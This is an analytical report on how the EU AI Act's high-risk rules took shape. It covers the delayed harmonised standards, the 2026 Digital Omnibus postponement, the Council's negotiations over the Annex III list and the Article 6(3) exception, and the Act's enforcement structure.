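That October, the two bodies adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards ready in the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission was still pressing for the "long-overdue standards" at the committee's meeting in Copenhagen that November.

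The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had published the reference to the first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, as the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers, meaning the internal procedures by which a company makes sure that it follows the Act. It does not specify how accurate a provider's system or how good its data must be. The other standards were still in development in late October, so more than five years after the Commission's reply to delegations, no harmonised standard was dedicated to any of the requirements the delegations had called vague.

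The rush has also made Slovakia's concern about private standard-setters more pressing, because handing late drafts to a small group can give outsiders less opportunity to contribute. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make this work more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

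### The postponement

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. For systems on the Annex III list, such as recruitment software, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI covered by EU product laws, such as AI in medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

The legislators gave their reasons in the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union. Recital 2 attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to delays in preparing standards and in setting up national governance and conformity assessment. Recital 40, which deals with the new dates, lists delays in standards, common specifications, "alternative guidance" and the establishment of national authorities. The legislators concluded that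 these delays put the application of the duties at risk and could raise costs significantly.

Missing standards were a main stated reason for the postponement, and both recitals mention them first. CEN and CENELEC were responsible for those standards. Other stated reasons were delays in the guidance and common specifications, for which the Commission was responsible, and delays with the authorities, for which national governments were responsible. Some of the governments whose delays helped to justify the postponement had asked for more time and clarity in 2021.

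The case for the delay is strongest for small companies. Standards are officially voluntary, but a company with no legal department may have no other affordable way to find out what "appropriate" means. The case is weaker for large providers, which can document and defend their own methods.

In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdogs, raised concerns about the delay. They asked the legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency. Job and loan applicants will lack the Act's high-risk protections in the meantime, though data protection and discrimination law still apply.

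The Act's grace period raises a more serious objection. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment system launched in November 2027 could remain on sale for years without meeting Articles 8 to 15. The postponement gives companies 16 more months to launch such systems, which the grace period then discourages them from improving much. Under the 2024 Act, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but there is no such date for those intended for private employers or banks.

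The new dates don't depend on when the standards are ready. In November 2025, the Commission proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with the present dates as final deadlines. The Council and the Parliament chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around fixed dates more easily, but if the remaining standards are late again, providers will have to work out for themselves what an "appropriate level" of accuracy is. They may also have little time to use the Commission's guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale, which is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties apply.

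## The high-risk list and governance, which the report did not assess

The requirements in Articles 8 to 15 apply only to high-risk systems, so governments could not judge the burden without knowing which systems would count as high-risk and who would enforce the rules. Portugal's June 2021 report assesses neither the high-risk list nor governance, because the telecom working party had not yet reached them. Slides published by Statewatch show that the Commission presented Article 6, which sets out how the Act classifies systems, on 7 September 2021 and Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, on 21 September. Governance followed in October.

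Portugal had nevertheless opened a debate on the list in May, among interior officials rather than telecom officials.

### Two routes to high risk

Under Article 6 as proposed, a system could become high-risk through product law or through Annex III. Kilian Gross, a Commission official, explained the product route in September. It applied to a system that was a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, if those laws required an outside body to assess the product. One example is diagnosis software that needs certification as a medical device. The Commission took the outside check as a sign that the product was risky.

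Annex III listed specific uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system intended for a listed use was high-risk, however little it influenced any decision. The Commission could add uses within the eight areas by delegated act.

### The interior ministries' debate

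In the Council of the EU's *High risk AI applications* (2021), dated 12 May, Portugal asked interior officials for their first assessment of Article 6(2) and Annex III. It also asked about the proposed ban on police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places. The telecom working party remained responsible for the bill, so interior officials could comment on it but not redraft it.

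The paper named the police tools on the high-risk list, including lie detectors, deepfake detection, profiling and crime analytics. The list would also affect some of the EU's own agencies, including Europol, the police agency, through its crime analytics tools. Portugal's main worry was that the requirements might discourage private companies from developing such tools.

Both this paper and its successor cited a position paper that 14 member states, including Portugal, had signed in October 2020. The signatories argued that sector and application alone could not determine serious risk, and that the likelihood and size of the harm should count too. Their objection applied to the approach of Annex III, which the Commission published six months later.

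The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dated 31 May, contains Portugal's revised text for ministers. It was more balanced in places than the earlier version. Portugal wrote of "clear obligations" instead of "an extensive range of obligations", and added that the law could increase public trust in police AI. But Portugal also raised new doubts. It warned against limiting technology before anyone knew the effects, suggested a separate impact assessment for justice and home affairs, and pointed out that the same application could be high-risk when the police used it but not when a private company did.

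Article 7 of the proposal contained an answer to that last point. Before adding a use to the list, the Commission had to consider whether people could opt out of the system and how much power its user had over them. A shop's software can cause real harm by wrongly flagging a customer, but the police have more power over the people they flag, including the power to arrest them.

Interior ministers discussed the bill on 8 June. According to the Council of the EU's *Justice and Home Affairs Council, 7-8 June 2021* (2021), they stressed that the police needed legal certainty to keep using new tools against crime while fully protecting citizens' rights. Slovenia recorded in September that the ministers had also called for a more detailed assessment of the bill's effect on policing.

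Portugal gave this exchange one paragraph in its June report to Coreper. The paragraph notes that ministers met to make a preliminary assessment of the bill's impact on police use of AI, but leaves out what they said. Portugal based its list of "main issues" on the telecom working party and its workshop, so the list did not include the interior ministers' concerns.

Statewatch obtained the 12 May paper and accused the Council of preparing to weaken the bill's safeguards. It considered the rules on high-risk AI and biometric surveillance "certainly not as strong as they could be", and read the paper as a sign that interior ministries already found them too strong. The criticism is partly fair. Portugal affirmed fundamental rights throughout and mostly asked questions, but nearly all its specific worries were about what the police might lose, and it did not ask whether the high-risk list had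 missed a dangerous police tool.

### The September workshop

Interior ministers repeated their call for a fuller assessment at an informal meeting in July, and Slovenia held an online workshop on 30 September. A week before the workshop, Slovenia told the Council's internal security committee that it was following up the ministers' request, according to the Council of the EU's *Standing Committee on Operational Cooperation on Internal Security (COSI)* (2021). Germany drew attention to an informal position paper on AI at the same committee meeting.

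The Council of the EU's *The proposed AI Regulation* (2021) lists the questions for the workshop, which Slovenia had updated with contributions from member states. Several continued the debate Portugal had started:

- Should police AI have its own law, or at least its own part of the Act?
- Which actual tools did the entries in Annex III cover? Would they include a program that picks out likely reoffenders using fixed rules?
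- If a company and Europol built a complex crime analysis system together, would some of the provider's duties fall on Europol?

Member states also asked whether people affected by police AI would have an effective legal remedy, how the bill would remove bias, and whether governments could set stricter national rules. These questions pointed towards stronger protection, so interior and justice officials were not simply asking for fewer rules. However, the demand for more flexibility was easier to turn into an amendment.

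### Slovenia's new list

Slovenia changed Annex III in its Council of the EU compromise text of 29 November 2021. It added systems that control digital infrastructure or serve as its safety components, systems that control emissions and pollution, and systems that insurers use to set premiums, underwrite policies and assess claims. It removed police crime analytics and rewrote Article 6 to make the product route clearer.

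Some of the changes closely follow member states' written comments in the Council of the EU table from that autumn. Austria had asked to add individual risk assessment in insurance to the list, and Poland had suggested adding underwriting. France wanted the entry on allocating tasks to workers to cover only allocation "based on individual behavior", and Slovenia used those words. The Netherlands proposed covering systems that steer pupils' learning at all levels of education, and Slovenia made that change too.

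These changes could not have come from the June report, which contains nothing on insurance, employment or schools. They are much more likely to have come from the comments, although matching wording doesn't prove that Slovenia took it from a particular state.

The table follows the entries that Slovenia added or removed, together with two that disappeared later.

| Use | Commission, April 2021 | Slovenia, November 2021 | General approach, December 2022 | Final Act, 2024 |
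|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | No | Yes | Critical infrastructure only | Critical infrastructure only |
| Pollution control | No | Yes | No | No |
| Insurance | No | Yes | Life and health only | Life and health only |
| Police crime analytics | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deepfake detection by police | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Checks on travel documents | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### Why crime analytics disappeared

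The deleted entry covered software that searches large data sets about people for unknown patterns or hidden relationships. A detective might use it to find links between phone records, bank transfers and burglary reports.

Four states objected to this entry or questioned it in the published parts of the autumn table:

- **Austria** used software to predict where burglaries would happen and had run it for seven years. It also needed to search terabytes of data in financial investigations.
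- **Belgium** thought the entry might cover a search engine that suggests related information, or a score warning officers about danger in a domestic violence case. The police might give up such tools to avoid the paperwork.
- **Estonia** wanted to make sure that the entry did not cover ordinary crime statistics.
- **Sweden** wrote that practically all police research and development would fall under it.

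Austria overstated its case when it wrote that some of this analysis "would no longer be possible", because a high-risk system is legal if it meets the requirements. Belgium's argument is stronger, since even a legal tool may not be worth the cost of compliance. But that cost has to be compared with the harm the tool can do, and a false link between two people can make an innocent person a suspect.

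Portugal, by contrast, asked for a longer list of police uses a few months after conveying the interior ministries' doubts as Presidency. As a member state, it asked Slovenia to add systems that decide where to send the police without using personal data, such as maps of crime "hotspots". It warned that biased records could lead to excessive surveillance of particular neighbourhoods. Slovenia did not add these systems.

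The interior ministries' concerns explain the deletion better than the June report does. Portugal's paper of 12 May named crime analytics and Europol, the September questions covered crime analysis systems again, and the states objected in October. The June report does not mention crime analytics. It is connected only indirectly, through the broad definition of AI, which it had identified as a problem and which Belgium and Sweden partly blamed for the breadth of the entry. But Slovenia narrowed the definition in the same text, so it would have had less reason to delete the entry as well if the definition had been the only concern.

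The documents do not prove that interior ministries caused the deletion. Slovenia gave no reason for it in the cover note, and the released table omits other comments on the entry. The four states also sent their comments to the telecom working party, so the table does not show which ministry wrote them. If the interior ministries did cause the deletion, they gained little else at the time, since the other six police entries stayed on the list and Slovenia extended them to anyone acting on behalf of the police.

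The final Act did not restore the entry for crime analytics, although the Parliament had kept it in its June 2023 position. Police software that profiles people during an investigation is still high-risk under a separate entry, but hotspot maps that use no personal data are not on the list.

### From a list to a list with exceptions

In their autumn comments, Denmark, Poland and Finland also raised a more basic objection about how much a listed system had to matter to a decision. Denmark noted that a program that sorted e-mails in a benefits office could become high-risk because it was part of the procedure for granting benefits. It wanted the list to cover only systems that could disadvantage a citizen and directly affect the final decision. Poland asked for a similar limit on recruitment software, and Finland asked how far the list covered systems that merely support human judgement.

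The French Presidency did not settle this issue, and its May 2022 progress report to the Council of the EU recorded concerns that the classification could include harmless systems. The Presidency gave the police more flexibility in other ways, for instance by letting them use a high-risk system in an emergency and ask afterwards for permission to skip the conformity assessment. Some delegations had wanted a separate law or chapter for policing and migration, but the "vast majority" supported a single set of rules.

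In its June 2022 options paper, Czechia then named the high-risk list as one of four unresolved issues, alongside the definition of AI, governance and national security. Luca Bertuzzi reported for Euractiv that governments could keep the French text, or add, delete or reword particular uses. They could also add general criteria for a significant risk and let providers judge whether their own systems met them. Another option was to treat fully automated decisions as high-risk in every case, and systems that inform a human decision as high-risk only if their information carried significant weight. Czechia also asked whether the Commission should be able to remove uses from the list as well as add them.

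In its general approach of December 2022, the Council chose a version of the last test, under which a listed system would not be high-risk if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. The Commission would also be able to remove uses from the list.

The final Act has a more detailed exception. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which can be the case when it does one of four things:

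- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it prepares for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Danish e-mail sorter would probably qualify as performing a narrow procedural task, but a program that estimates how much a benefits office has overpaid each claimant probably would not, because it uses personal data to evaluate people's circumstances.

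Providers decide for themselves whether the exception applies. They must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database, which authorities can use to find systems that providers have wrongly exempted. The reliability of the exception therefore depends on how well authorities check those entries.

### The proposed authorities

The Commission wanted national authorities to do most of the enforcement. The telecom working party examined this part of the bill on 26 October 2021, according to the Council of the EU agenda. In *Proposal for AI Act*, Gross (2021) explained the scheme to delegations.

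Each state would choose a national supervisory authority as its single contact point. The same body would normally also act as market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on sale, and as notifying authority, which approves the bodies that carry out outside assessments. Financial supervisors would instead oversee AI in banks, and either a data protection authority or an existing police supervisor would oversee AI used by the police.

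Suppose an authority in one country found that a recruitment system broke the rules. It would order the provider to fix the system and, if the provider failed to do so, could take the system off the national market. Other states and the Commission would have three months to object. If no one objected, the other states would have to take similar measures. If anyone did, the Commission would decide within nine months.

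A European Artificial Intelligence Board would advise the Commission and help make national practice consistent. It would consist of the national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, and the Commission would chair it.

### What states wanted instead

Governments wanted effective enforcement, but many worried about its cost. According to the Council of the EU (2021), telecommunications ministers said at their October 2021 video conference that the governance structure should be "light". That month, Czechia complained that banks and non-bank lenders using the same kind of credit-scoring system could have different supervisors.

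France's Council of the EU text of 6 May 2022 gave member states more control. One of their representatives would chair the Board, and the Commission would attend without a vote. Eight independent experts would also join the Board, two each from small companies, large companies, universities and civil society. France also removed the national supervisory authority so that states could divide the work as they liked.

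Some delegations thought this left too much to individual countries. According to Bertuzzi, the Czech options paper reported that several governments feared they lacked the staff and expertise to enforce the Act. A small country might have to examine a complex system that a multinational had spent years developing. Czechia suggested EU testing facilities, a shared pool of experts and an emergency mechanism to help states quickly. The Board could also guide market surveillance, or the Commission could investigate companies directly in exceptional cases. Czechia warned that this last option would have practical and financial consequences.

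The two demands were hard to reconcile because a light national structure leaves a country short of experts. The general approach kept enforcement national but added EU testing facilities and a pool of experts. It also dropped France's eight independent experts from the Board.

### General-purpose AI and the final structure

General-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, strengthened the case for more central enforcement. The June 2021 report does not mention these systems. Slovenia added them to the Council's text that November in Article 52a. Under that article, placing such a system on the market would not trigger the Act's requirements, because the high-risk list depends on a system's intended purpose and Slovenia treated these systems as having none. A company that gave one a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, would become responsible for it.

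The final Act abandons that approach and imposes duties on the developers of general-purpose models themselves, which the Commission enforces through its AI Office. *EU AI Act* (2024), an overview by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, places the office inside the Commission's digital department. *Recital 148*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, notes that the Act's references to the AI Office mean the Commission, so the office is not a separate agency.

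National authorities still oversee most other systems. Each state must have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority, and one market surveillance authority must serve as its contact point. According to *CHAPTER VII*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the articles, the Board has one representative per state, and the AI Office attends without a vote. A panel of scientific experts and a forum of companies, researchers and civil society groups give advice. The Commission did not get the Board chair it had proposed for itself in 2021, but it gained direct power over the companies that develop the largest models.

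The Digital Omnibus extended that power in 2026. The Commission had proposed that the AI Office also supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company develops both, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Council and the Parliament accepted a larger role for the office but kept national supervision in areas such as policing, border management, the courts and finance. A company that builds a recruitment tool now answers mainly to the Commission if it uses its own general-purpose model, and usually to a national authority if it uses another company's.
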